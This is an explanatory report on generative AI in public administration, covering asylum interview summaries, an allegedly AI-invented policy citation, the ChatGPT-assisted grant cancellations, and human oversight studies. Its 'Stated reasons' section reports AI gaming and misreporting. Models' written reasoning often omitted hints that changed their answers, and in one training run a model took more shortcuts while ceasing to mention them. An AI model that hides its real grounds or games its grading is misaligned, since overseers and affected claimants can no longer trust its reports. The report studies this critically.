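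The wording of the instructions can affect the output more than chance does. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food benefits. They asked for each comment's position and main argument, in five different wordings. Whatever the wording, the models correctly identified support or opposition in 92% to 97% of the comments that the researchers had checked. The main arguments they identified were much less stable. GPT-5.4 sorted the comments into 288 themes with one version of the instructions and 196 with another.

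The choice of model made an even larger difference. All four models agreed on both position and theme for only 1.4% of the comments. When Najera and colleagues gave them a fixed list of 17 categories, agreement rose to 29.9%, and each model's overall accuracy changed little over ten runs. This suggests that models are fairly consistent on narrow questions and much less so on open ones. In Novak's case, "Is the balance above €5,000?" is narrow, while "Would a refusal cause hardship?" is open. An office might be more tempted to use a language model for the open question because a simple rule cannot answer it.

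Variation in generative outputs makes equal treatment harder to guarantee. Two tenants with the same income, savings and debts might receive different recommendations because one described her situation more fluently, or because the server was busier when it handled one of the requests. Lawful discretion allows different outcomes, but a public body should be able to justify them by differences in the facts of the cases.

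### Stated reasons

When someone asks a model why it recommended a refusal, it writes an explanation that is probable given the question and the text so far. This explanation may describe what led to the recommendation, but the procedure doesn't guarantee that it does. Reasoning that the model writes before it answers is better evidence, because the model calculates its answer partly from those words. But something in the file can still affect the answer without appearing in that reasoning.

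Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer. To test this, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, the model argued for its answer without mentioning the hint. A surname or postcode could influence a recommendation on a benefit claim in the same hidden way, although both models are now old and the study used hints planted in exam questions rather than benefit claims.

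Google published newer evidence in October, when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the model's safety work in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The evidence comes from a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google's training process accidentally penalised the model for writing about shortcuts (ways to earn a good grade without properly doing the task). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

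The experiment did not involve administrative decisions, but it suggests that if an agency trains a model by penalising drafts that mention improper considerations, those considerations may disappear from the text and still influence the decision. Written reasoning is still useful for finding problems. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety team argues that it is a very useful tool and worth preserving. The team wants to monitor models for dangerous behaviour, and for that purpose a partial record is much better than none. A claimant who receives one refusal letter, however, needs to know whether its reasons are the real ones.

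The duty to give reasons has two purposes, and a language model serves the first better than the second. First, reasons should let a claimant and a court check whether the law and the facts support the outcome. A letter that cites the right rule and the right bank balance can pass this check whether an official or a model wrote it, and a model may well write a clearer letter than a hurried official. Second, reasons should disclose the authority's actual grounds for its decision. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), a homelessness case, the English Court of Appeal did not let a council defend its decision with reasons that differed from those in its letter.

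Human reasons are not always faithful either, because officials sometimes decide on instinct and justify the decision later. But an official can take responsibility for a reason, and a tribunal can question her about it. She can also take responsibility for a model's reasons once she has checked them against the file and accepted them. If the model decided alone, the letter may be a good argument for the refusal but not a reliable account of how the model reached it. Novak could then disprove every reason in the letter and still not know what had counted against her.

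It is easier to trace what influenced the output of a rule-based or scoring system. A rule-based system can record which rule it applied, and an analyst can at least test how a score changes when one piece of data changes. An analyst can run the same kind of test on a language model by removing the surname from a file and comparing the results over many runs. This is more reliable than asking the model whether the surname mattered.

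### Supplier updates

A public body usually rents access to a model that runs on the supplier's computers. When the supplier retrains the model, the probabilities behind every sentence it generates can change. A programmer who edits a rule-based system can list the lines that changed, but no such list exists for a language model, so the public body has to rerun its own cases to find out how they are affected.

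In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether given numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. It had not necessarily lost the capability, but an office using the same instructions for this task would have had worse results in June than in March. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period.

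Suppliers now release models faster than most public bodies can test them. TecAdmin lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November 2026. Many suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version, which prevents unannounced changes, but they eventually retire that version. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027. A dispute over a benefit can last longer than that, and a tribunal examining how the system treated similar files might find that the model no longer existed.

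Model updates affect equal treatment over time and make a decision harder to reconstruct on appeal. To change its savings limit, the city would have to amend its rules, usually in public, whereas a model update could make hardship recommendations stricter without any official deciding that they should be. Keeping the instructions, the model version and the full output for each case would at least show what the official received.

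### Better models and inconsistent officials

Much of the evidence above comes from old or cheap models, and the best current models make fewer errors on many of these tasks. However, public bodies do not necessarily use the best models. Moon and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 on local computers because the child-welfare files were too sensitive to send elsewhere, and by 2026 that model was well behind the best. Tight budgets and slow procurement also lead agencies to use weaker models. An agency therefore learns little from the latest model's error rate unless it uses that model, and it can learn more by testing its own system on its own past cases.

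Generative AI should also be compared with the officials who would otherwise do the work. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared AI products with lawyers on legal research questions. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that both specialised and general models were at least as accurate as the lawyers. However, research questions are easier to grade than decisions about people, because a benefit claim or an asylum application often depends on disputed facts.

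In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a decision of that kind, a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the conviction. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Such consistency would help Novak if the law favored her, but it might not help her under the hardship clause, where her circumstances matter.

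Officials can decide similar cases very differently. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared US asylum decisions for applicants of the same nationality in the same office or court. In one regional asylum office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68%. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. The caseloads may have differed somewhat, but it is hard to believe that they differed by that much. The figures are old and come from one country, but they show that replacing a model with officials does not by itself ensure equal treatment.

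People also change their minds about how to read a text. In the study of public comments, one human annotator labelled 40 comments, then revised 52.5% of the labels after seeing the models' labels. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 22.5% after seeing the other models' labels. Najera and colleagues warn that these revisions do not measure quality, since a second look may improve a label.

Human and machine errors also spread differently. If two of the housing office's forty officials misread the rule on loans from relatives, about one affected claimant in twenty gets a wrong decision, and a colleague may notice the discrepancy. If all forty rely on a model that regularly fails to apply the rule, most of the affected claimants may get the same wrong decision, and their decisions show no discrepancy. The city can correct a shared error for everyone at once, which it can't do with forty people's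 habits, but only after someone discovers it.

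## What happened when officials relied on AI summaries and AI-written reasons?

The UK Home Office uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, and in 2025 US officials used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel. Both cases left unusually detailed records because campaigners, inspectors and judges demanded them. The main concern with the asylum tools is that a model may get someone's case wrong. The grant cancellations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had answered every question correctly.

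### The asylum pilots

Caseworkers at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decide who receives asylum. They interview the applicant, compare her account with what the ministry knows about her country, and judge whether she has a well-founded fear of persecution there. The ministry has a generative AI tool for each source of evidence. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises the ministry's notes on conditions in each country.

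The Home Office tried both tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In each pilot, some caseworkers used the tool and a comparison group did not.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May to June, September to October | October to December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
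| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Follow-up interviews | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The summaries cut the time caseworkers spent reviewing a transcript by 32%, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes when the caseworker wrote the decision. These savings are large, but the estimates are rough. Caseworkers logged their own cases, and the ministry chose the offices because they were available. The comparison group for the summaries had only 15 people in each phase, so a few unusually slow readers could have changed the average.

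Users had mixed opinions of both tools. The ministry discarded the six survey responses from the second phase of the summary pilot, which left responses from 26 caseworkers. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount of information. The ministry also reported that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Campaigners often quote that figure, but if it comes from the same survey, it represents six people. Users of the search tool found its answers sufficient for 82% of their queries, but only 54% of those who responded would have kept using it.

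The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample from each group using Calibre, the ministry's quality assurance system, and a similar share of decisions passed in both. The ministry did not publish the sample size, but it cannot have been large enough to rule out a serious effect. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by Britain's chief inspector of borders and immigration, reports that 51% of sampled decisions were satisfactory and 7% were probably wrong in the year to March 2025, which includes the whole pilot. At those rates, even if reviewers had checked all 429 cases logged in the summary pilot, chance alone could have produced a gap of about 11 percentage points in the share of satisfactory decisions. The share of probably wrong decisions could have risen from 7% to 12% without being distinguishable from chance.

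The quality scores are also unreliable. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions in the year to October 2025 were satisfactory. The Home Office's figure for the same period was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two.

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before any caseworker saw it. They withdrew 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. This was a sensible precaution with real asylum claims, but it meant that everyone in the test group worked from summaries the specialists had approved. The pilot therefore could not show whether caseworkers notice a bad summary or what they do with one. Reviewers blamed none of the failed decisions on the tool, but the specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to cause a failure.

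The specialists may also have missed some errors. Senior caseworkers check the technical specialists' work, and in the year to March 2025 they found only 28% of the specialists' work on decisions satisfactory. A caseworker would have had trouble finding any remaining errors because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left these references out to keep the pilot technically simple.

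None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decision. That is weak evidence, since people often fail to notice what influences them. According to the Home Office's *Asylum*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, evaluators at the Cabinet Office had reviewed and agreed the pilots' methods. Those methods were reasonable for estimating time savings, but for everything else the Home Office itself recommended continuous monitoring and a full evaluation after the rollout.

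### Checks since the rollout

The Home Office gave the search tool to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Both tools use GPT-4o, a 2024 model, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group.

Specialists no longer read every summary before a caseworker does. They check a sample. Illingworth (2026) reports the results in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, based on replies to freedom of information requests. Of 203 summaries, 139 passed and 45 failed. The figures don't include a result for the other 19.

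The failure rate is therefore 22% of all the summaries checked, or 24% of those with a known result. If the 19 without a known result had all failed, it would be 32%. If specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, 45 failures would be consistent with a true rate of about 17% to 28% (95% confidence interval). The Home Office has not published how it picks them, and a sample that favours difficult cases would make the tool look worse than it is.

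Specialists also seem to disagree about what counts as a failure. Summaries that fail or that someone flags go to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed again. If all 56 came from the original sample and the second verdict is final, the failure rate drops to about 15% (range about 11% to 20%).

Open Rights Group points out that the failure rate is higher than the 9% in the pilot, but the two checks used different criteria, so the comparison is suggestive at best. In the pilot, specialists withdrew a summary if it was inaccurate or missing information. Illingworth reports that since the rollout, they have scored each summary on five criteria, and a summary fails only if it is not useful for getting to know the case or scores 2 or below for factual consistency. One of the five is relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance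 score does not fail the summary.

A specialist could still fail a summary with a serious omission by judging it not useful, but the rule doesn't require this. A fluent, accurate summary can be useful for getting to know a case even if it leaves out the one threat that would have justified asylum. If specialists apply the rule as written, the 22% will exclude some of the omissions that the pilot's 9% was meant to include.

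Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. The true share is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Illingworth reaches a similar figure by assuming one summary for each of the roughly 17,500 cases the Home Office handles a month, or about 70,000 over four months. That total looks too high, since fewer than 50,000 people were waiting for a first decision in November 2025. If the tool had produced 20,000 summaries, the share checked would be about 1%.

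A sample of 203 summaries is enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate, whether the total is 20,000 or 70,000, because precision depends on the number sampled. In the pilot, specialists stopped the bad summaries they found before anyone used them. Now such a small share is checked that almost every bad summary reaches a caseworker without a prior check.

Caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports about summaries in four months. If even 15% of summaries are bad, caseworkers reported only a tiny fraction of the bad ones. They may not notice the errors, or they may notice them and not bother to report them. The first explanation is much more worrying for applicants, but the number of reports doesn't show which is right.

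### Whether caseworkers still read the transcript

The Home Office's main response to these concerns is that a bad summary should not affect the decision. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence specific to a claimant before they decide. He added that regular quality checks assess whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

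Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes saved were time previously spent reviewing the transcript. In his view, the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the transcript, so ministers cannot promise both the time saving and a full reading of the transcript.

This objection is good but too strong. Reading a summary first can make a long transcript easier to follow, and people in the pilot described the summaries as a refresher. Some caseworkers would also have recently conducted the interview themselves, so they could safely skim more than someone who had never met the applicant. In a survey by Tuckett's inspectors, 73% of caseworkers said their unit often or always used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also decides the claim.

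Even so, some of the saved time probably comes from caseworkers not reading everything. Tuckett describes a workforce with strong reasons to cut corners. In the same survey, 84% of caseworkers believed that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 2% believed they prioritised quality. Most thought their targets were set at the wrong level. Caseworker turnover at the ministry was 42% in the year to May 2025, and those who left had typically been in the job for about 11 months, so many of the people using the summaries are new.

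The monthly quality check that ministers rely on also would not establish whether caseworkers rely on the summary instead of the transcript. Reviewers check whether the caseworker considered the documents, but they do not examine the summary. A decision could discuss everything the summary mentioned and appear complete to a reviewer who had not read the transcript closely. The Home Office could get better evidence by logging whether caseworkers open the transcript and for how long, and by comparing decisions in cases where the summary later turned out to be wrong.

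### The legal opinion and the Home Office's reply

In March 2026, before the summary tool's rollout, Open Rights Group published a legal opinion it had commissioned, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*. The lawyers who wrote it concluded that the ministry was failing to follow the government's own AI guidance in significant respects, or that there were serious concerns that it was. According to the group's later summary, they thought this failure was likely to be unlawful.

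Much of the opinion relies on the difference between tools that find text and tools that write it. An ordinary search tool returns the ministry's note on Morocco, and the caseworker reads the note. The AI tools write new text about the note or the interview, and can leave out a fact that the law requires the caseworker to consider. The Electronic Immigration Network reports that the lawyers saw "a significant risk" of this if caseworkers relied on summaries instead of reviewing all the evidence. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much of the transcript caseworkers still read.

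The lawyers made two other arguments that depend less on it. An applicant can correct the record of her interview, but she never sees the summary, so she cannot correct inaccurate statements about herself there. The lawyers thought this might breach data protection law. They also doubted that the ministry had met its duty to consider how the tools affect different groups. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the ministry concedes that the numbers were too small to test every characteristic.

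The opinion also criticises the evidence on accuracy. The ministry did not publish how many of the withdrawn summaries contained invented facts and how many contained other mistakes. It published no error rate for the search tool. The 5% sometimes quoted is the share of survey respondents who were not confident in the tool's accuracy, which would be two people out of 39.

Lawyers working for a campaign group that wants the tools suspended wrote this legal opinion, and they had to rely on public information. The opinion does not have the force of a court judgment. A court might find that requiring caseworkers to read all the evidence is an adequate safeguard, or it might ask for proof that they do so.

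The Home Office has not changed its position. After another report by Open Rights Group, it said that AI does not replace human decisions and that trained specialists decide asylum claims, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*. It also said that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results. In August 2026 the minister then responsible, Anna Turley, confirmed that the department does not specifically tell applicants when it has used AI to consider their claims.

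### A refusal that cited a missing document

In July 2026 a judge in the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, could not find a document that the Home Office had used to refuse asylum to a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child. She said she had been forced into marriage as a child, raped, and abused for years, and she feared that her husband, a convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned. The refusal letter cited a country policy note from July 2021, according to which Morocco offered women in her position enough protection.

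The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, which draws on Guardian reporting, says the judge concluded that a note cited by the Home Office had apparently never existed. Its existence could not be confirmed from the public record or by the ministry's own country policy team. The judge thought the references to it bore "hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence". He wrote that if AI had produced them, this was an extremely serious failing by the Home Office, and he compared relying on the note to relying on bogus evidence.

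The judge suspected AI but did not establish that anyone had used it, and the Home Office did not address the suspicion when journalists asked. People also miscite documents without using AI. The ministry later produced an unpublished internal note on Morocco, and a caseworker might have read it and given it the wrong title. But that would not explain the error in substance, because the note contained no general finding that women fleeing violent husbands or forced marriages would be safe in Morocco. According to the note, child marriage was widespread and Moroccan law did not explicitly criminalise marital rape.

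Other evidence makes the judge's suspicion plausible. Tuckett's inspectors found that staff had inappropriately used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews, although the ministry did not allow Copilot for this work. Managers told the inspectors they had dealt with these instances. In the inspectors' survey of 252 caseworkers in summer 2025, 38 reported using AI tools other than the two official ones. These findings do not establish what happened in the Moroccan case, but they show that a ministry can evaluate its official tools carefully and still not know how its staff produce their letters.

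A caseworker could have caught the false citation by looking for the note. Caseworkers who use the official search tool are supposed to open the full country note before relying on it, but nobody seems to have done so before the refusal went out. The Upper Tribunal normally hears appeals from a lower tribunal, so a judge there had probably missed the false citation too.

The woman's appeal was still open at the end of July. The missing note makes the decision to refuse her unsafe whether a person or AI invented it, so the tribunal can decide her case without settling which did.

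### The cancelled humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US federal agency that pays for research, books and museum projects. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million, in the largest mass cancellation in the agency's history. Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by the Trump administration, had selected the grants. Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several individual recipients sued.

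When the grants were cancelled, Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, lost the rest of a $60,000 fellowship partway through the year. According to her complaint, the terms of the grant required her to take leave from her teaching job. Lee Jasperse lost an entire research fellowship that depended on $30,000 from the agency. The plaintiffs said that all the recipients got materially identical notices, so no one could tell from the notice what was wrong with their own project.

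DOGE staff had used ChatGPT to help sort the grants. They gave it short descriptions of projects and asked whether each related "at all" to DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). The prompt told it to answer yes or no and then explain, all in fewer than 120 characters, or about twenty words, which left room to name a project's subject but not to assess its merits.

A grant application normally gets far more attention. According to McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), panels of scholars review it first, then the agency's staff, then a council of private citizens whom the president appoints. The chair decides last, and chairs have followed the council's recommendation more than 90% of the time. Congress specified what the chair may do if a recipient fails to carry out a grant's purpose, such as considering that failure in future applications.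 It did not authorise mass cancellation on the grounds that a new administration disagreed with earlier choices.

The question put to ChatGPT also fit poorly with the agency's legal purpose. By law, the agency may support work that reflects the diversity of American heritage, including the culture of minority and tribal communities. Such work plainly relates to diversity, so an accurate model should have answered yes. A more accurate model would have marked more of the projects that Congress had expressly allowed the agency to fund.

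The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context for the officials. McMahon, a federal judge in New York, rejected this defence on 7 May 2026 and ruled for the plaintiffs without a trial. She found, on the undisputed evidence, that DOGE officials had exercised decisive authority over which grants to cancel. The defence could not have helped the government much after that finding. The selection was the officials' own whether they made up their own minds or followed ChatGPT, because even in the second case they had chosen the question and acted on the answers.

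McMahon gave three grounds for her ruling:

- The cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The plaintiffs had argued that the government targeted projects for their viewpoint.
- They violated the guarantee of equal protection that courts read into the Fifth Amendment.
- They were *ultra vires*, or beyond the officials' legal powers, because no statute gave DOGE authority over these grants.

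None of these grounds is a rule about AI. The cancellations would have had the same defects if DOGE staff had searched the descriptions for keywords or read all 1,400 files themselves, asking the same question. An agency with proper authority that used ChatGPT to apply a lawful criterion would be in a different legal position.

The plaintiffs also argued that the government had acted arbitrarily by cancelling grants en masse without considering each one. This argument would matter more for ordinary uses of AI, because under US administrative law it could have led to a ruling on how much individual attention an official must give a case after a model has sorted it. But it was not among the three grounds on which McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs, and a district court's decision does not bind other judges anyway.

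### Responsibility for an adopted output

British ministers and the US government both defended themselves by saying that people had made the decisions and the model had only helped. If that is true, the officials are more clearly responsible for what they adopted. A caseworker who signs a refusal presents its reasons as her own, so she cannot excuse a reference to a non-existent country note by saying she didn't write the sentence. In the Moroccan case, the judge described the possible use of AI as a failing by the Home Office, not by a software supplier.

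The defence that a human decided is stronger when the official can show what she did with the AI output. If the housing official in Ana Novak's case notes that she read the brother's letter and explains why the loan still counts as savings, an incomplete summary has done no harm. The same record would protect her if someone later accused her of letting the model decide. Without it, neither Novak nor a court can check whether a human decided.

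In practice, a public body has to answer for an error only if someone finds it. National associations backed the humanities scholars, and the court had emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the officials involved. In the asylum appeal, the refusal letter mentioned the missing note, so the judge knew to look for it. An applicant whose summary left out a threat against her would have no such clue, because she doesn't see the summary or learn that it exists.

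She can still appeal, and a tribunal that hears her account directly may grant her asylum without anyone finding out that the summary was wrong. The Home Office might then learn nothing from the mistake. Tuckett found that after the Home Office changed its casework software, it could no longer give its asylum offices data on the results of appeals against their decisions. It expected to fix this by the end of 2025, a few months before it gave the summary tool to every caseworker.

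## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The Home Office, the US government and Austria's employment service all defended their software by saying that a person made the decision. That defence, like most safeguards for AI in government, depends on officials noticing and correcting bad outputs. Researchers have tested whether people do this by giving them wrong advice from software and counting how often they follow it.

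Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake. They may follow a wrong output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias), or reject a correct one because they distrust the software (algorithm aversion). Telling officials to be more sceptical reduces the first kind of mistake but can increase the second, so reviewers need to know when to trust the software.

### Green's two objections

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 does. Another 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

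Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these documents ask. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. American judges, by contrast, often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which pushed up detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green doubts that requiring "meaningful" involvement would help much, because judges, for example, already have the authority to disagree with the software and tend to use it badly.

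His second objection is that the promise of a human check makes flawed software acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing as long as judges kept their discretion. Allegheny County said its child-welfare tool had few, if any, unintended ill effects because staff were willing to use their own judgement. If staff cannot correct the software's errors, such assurances create a false sense of security. They also let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for a bad decision to the clerk who signed it.

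The first objection is too sweeping. Most of Green's evidence concerns scores and predictions, and he cites an evaluation in which Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The second is harder to test, because a survey of policies cannot show what agencies would have done without the human check. But Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that human oversight works. That criticism holds even if some reviewers do well. He would let an agency use an algorithm only after the agency had shown that its form of oversight works and had won public approval.

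### Experiments with scores and predictions

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how each had performed.

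About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

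Even this weak influence changed who was successful. Participants who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair AI showed no preference, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. A public body therefore cannot assume that its officials are filtering out a tool's bias just because they often disagree with it.

The experiment gave participants some reason to go along with the discrimination. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants had performed, and most would have earned more by following either AI every time. Officials do not usually earn money from individual decisions, but they do have targets. The 13 professionals interviewed afterwards tended to put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness.

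Participants also followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. Researchers call this selective adherence, where people accept advice that fits their existing beliefs, often stereotypes, and resist advice that does not. Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier public sector work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted. The first experiment found no automation bias, meaning that people did not defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In the second, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference.

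Alon-Barkat and Busuioc later repeated the test with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran it soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to check childcare benefits, so the civil servants may have been unusually alert to the problem.

Selective adherence is hard to detect from an office's overall figures. An official who suspects that applicants with foreign surnames hide their savings might accept a fraud flag on Ana Novak's file but question the same flag on the file of a neighbour with a local surname. The official would override the tool about as often as her colleagues do, but applicants' surnames would influence which flags she overrode.

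The most encouraging result comes from actual casework. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that when a technical fault made Allegheny's screening tool show some wrong scores, staff were less likely to follow a score if it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had details from the call reporting the family, so they could notice when a score did not fit. The paper also reviews earlier research, which found that complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on software, while having to answer to others for a decision makes them rely on it less.

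### Experiments with language models

A language model can also give reasons and sources for its advice, which may help a reviewer find a mistake or persuade her that there is none. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can usually establish which answer was right.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Half had access to the model's ordinary advice, and the other half to advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers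 Clinicians Wrong*.

Despite the training, doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20).

However, some of the gap may reflect the good advice that the second group did not get, rather than automation bias. Even a doctor who spotted all three errors would have had less help than a colleague with six correct recommendations. Because no group worked without AI, the trial cannot show whether bad advice is worse than no advice.

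The size of the effect also depends on how the advice is presented. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a similar trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. Doctors who saw accuracy ratings along with the advice scored 7.6 points higher.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether reviewers catch errors in cited text. The researchers built CORA, a system that searches medical literature and answers questions with citations. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions about skin disease without help. After each one, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether its sources supported it, and could revise their own. The researchers did not plant CORA's errors.

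The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. This large net gain depended heavily on the citations.

| | Doctor thought a source supported CORA | Doctor thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor was wrong, CORA was right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor was right, CORA was wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

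Doctors who had been right gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases when a wrong answer seemed to have a source behind it, but in only 2 of 25 when it did not. The difference is too large to dismiss, even though the numbers are small and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random. A doctor already inclined to accept an answer may have read its sources more generously.

The doctors had reason to trust citations. When most of the doctors who rated a question saw support in the sources, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But citations are misleading in some of the cases where a check matters most.

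Trust in the model itself similarly helps in some cases and hurts in others. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, found that those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

### What carries over to a benefits office

The experiments with scores apply most directly when a language model recommends an outcome, such as refusing Novak's claim, because an official can accept or resist that recommendation selectively, as she can with a score. The experiments provide little evidence about whether she would spot an invented fact in a paragraph, because a score contains no text to check.

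The results on cited text apply closely to AI-drafted decisions. A draft might cite the city's savings limit correctly but overlook the section on loans from relatives. An official who looked up the citation would find a real rule that seemed to justify the refusal. Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that this would make her more likely to abandon a correct first impression, though in many offices she would see the draft before forming any view.

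The medical trials probably overstate how well officials would catch errors in AI summaries. The doctors had the full written case, so they could compare the advice with the facts. An official who reads only a summary cannot do that, and the Home Office pilot did not test whether caseworkers notice bad summaries.

Errors were also far more common in the two trials with planted mistakes than they should be in a working system. A doctor who finds one mistake in six cases has more reason to keep checking than an official who has read 50 good drafts in a row. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. Better models should make fewer errors, but reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

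Doctors and benefits officials also do different work. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on access to US food assistance, mentions a randomised trial in which language-model chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. This suggests that chatbots could help officials search a policy manual, but deciding whether a refusal would cause hardship is a different task.

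### When a person and a model do better together

People who use a model often do better than people who work alone, but they less often do better than the model alone.

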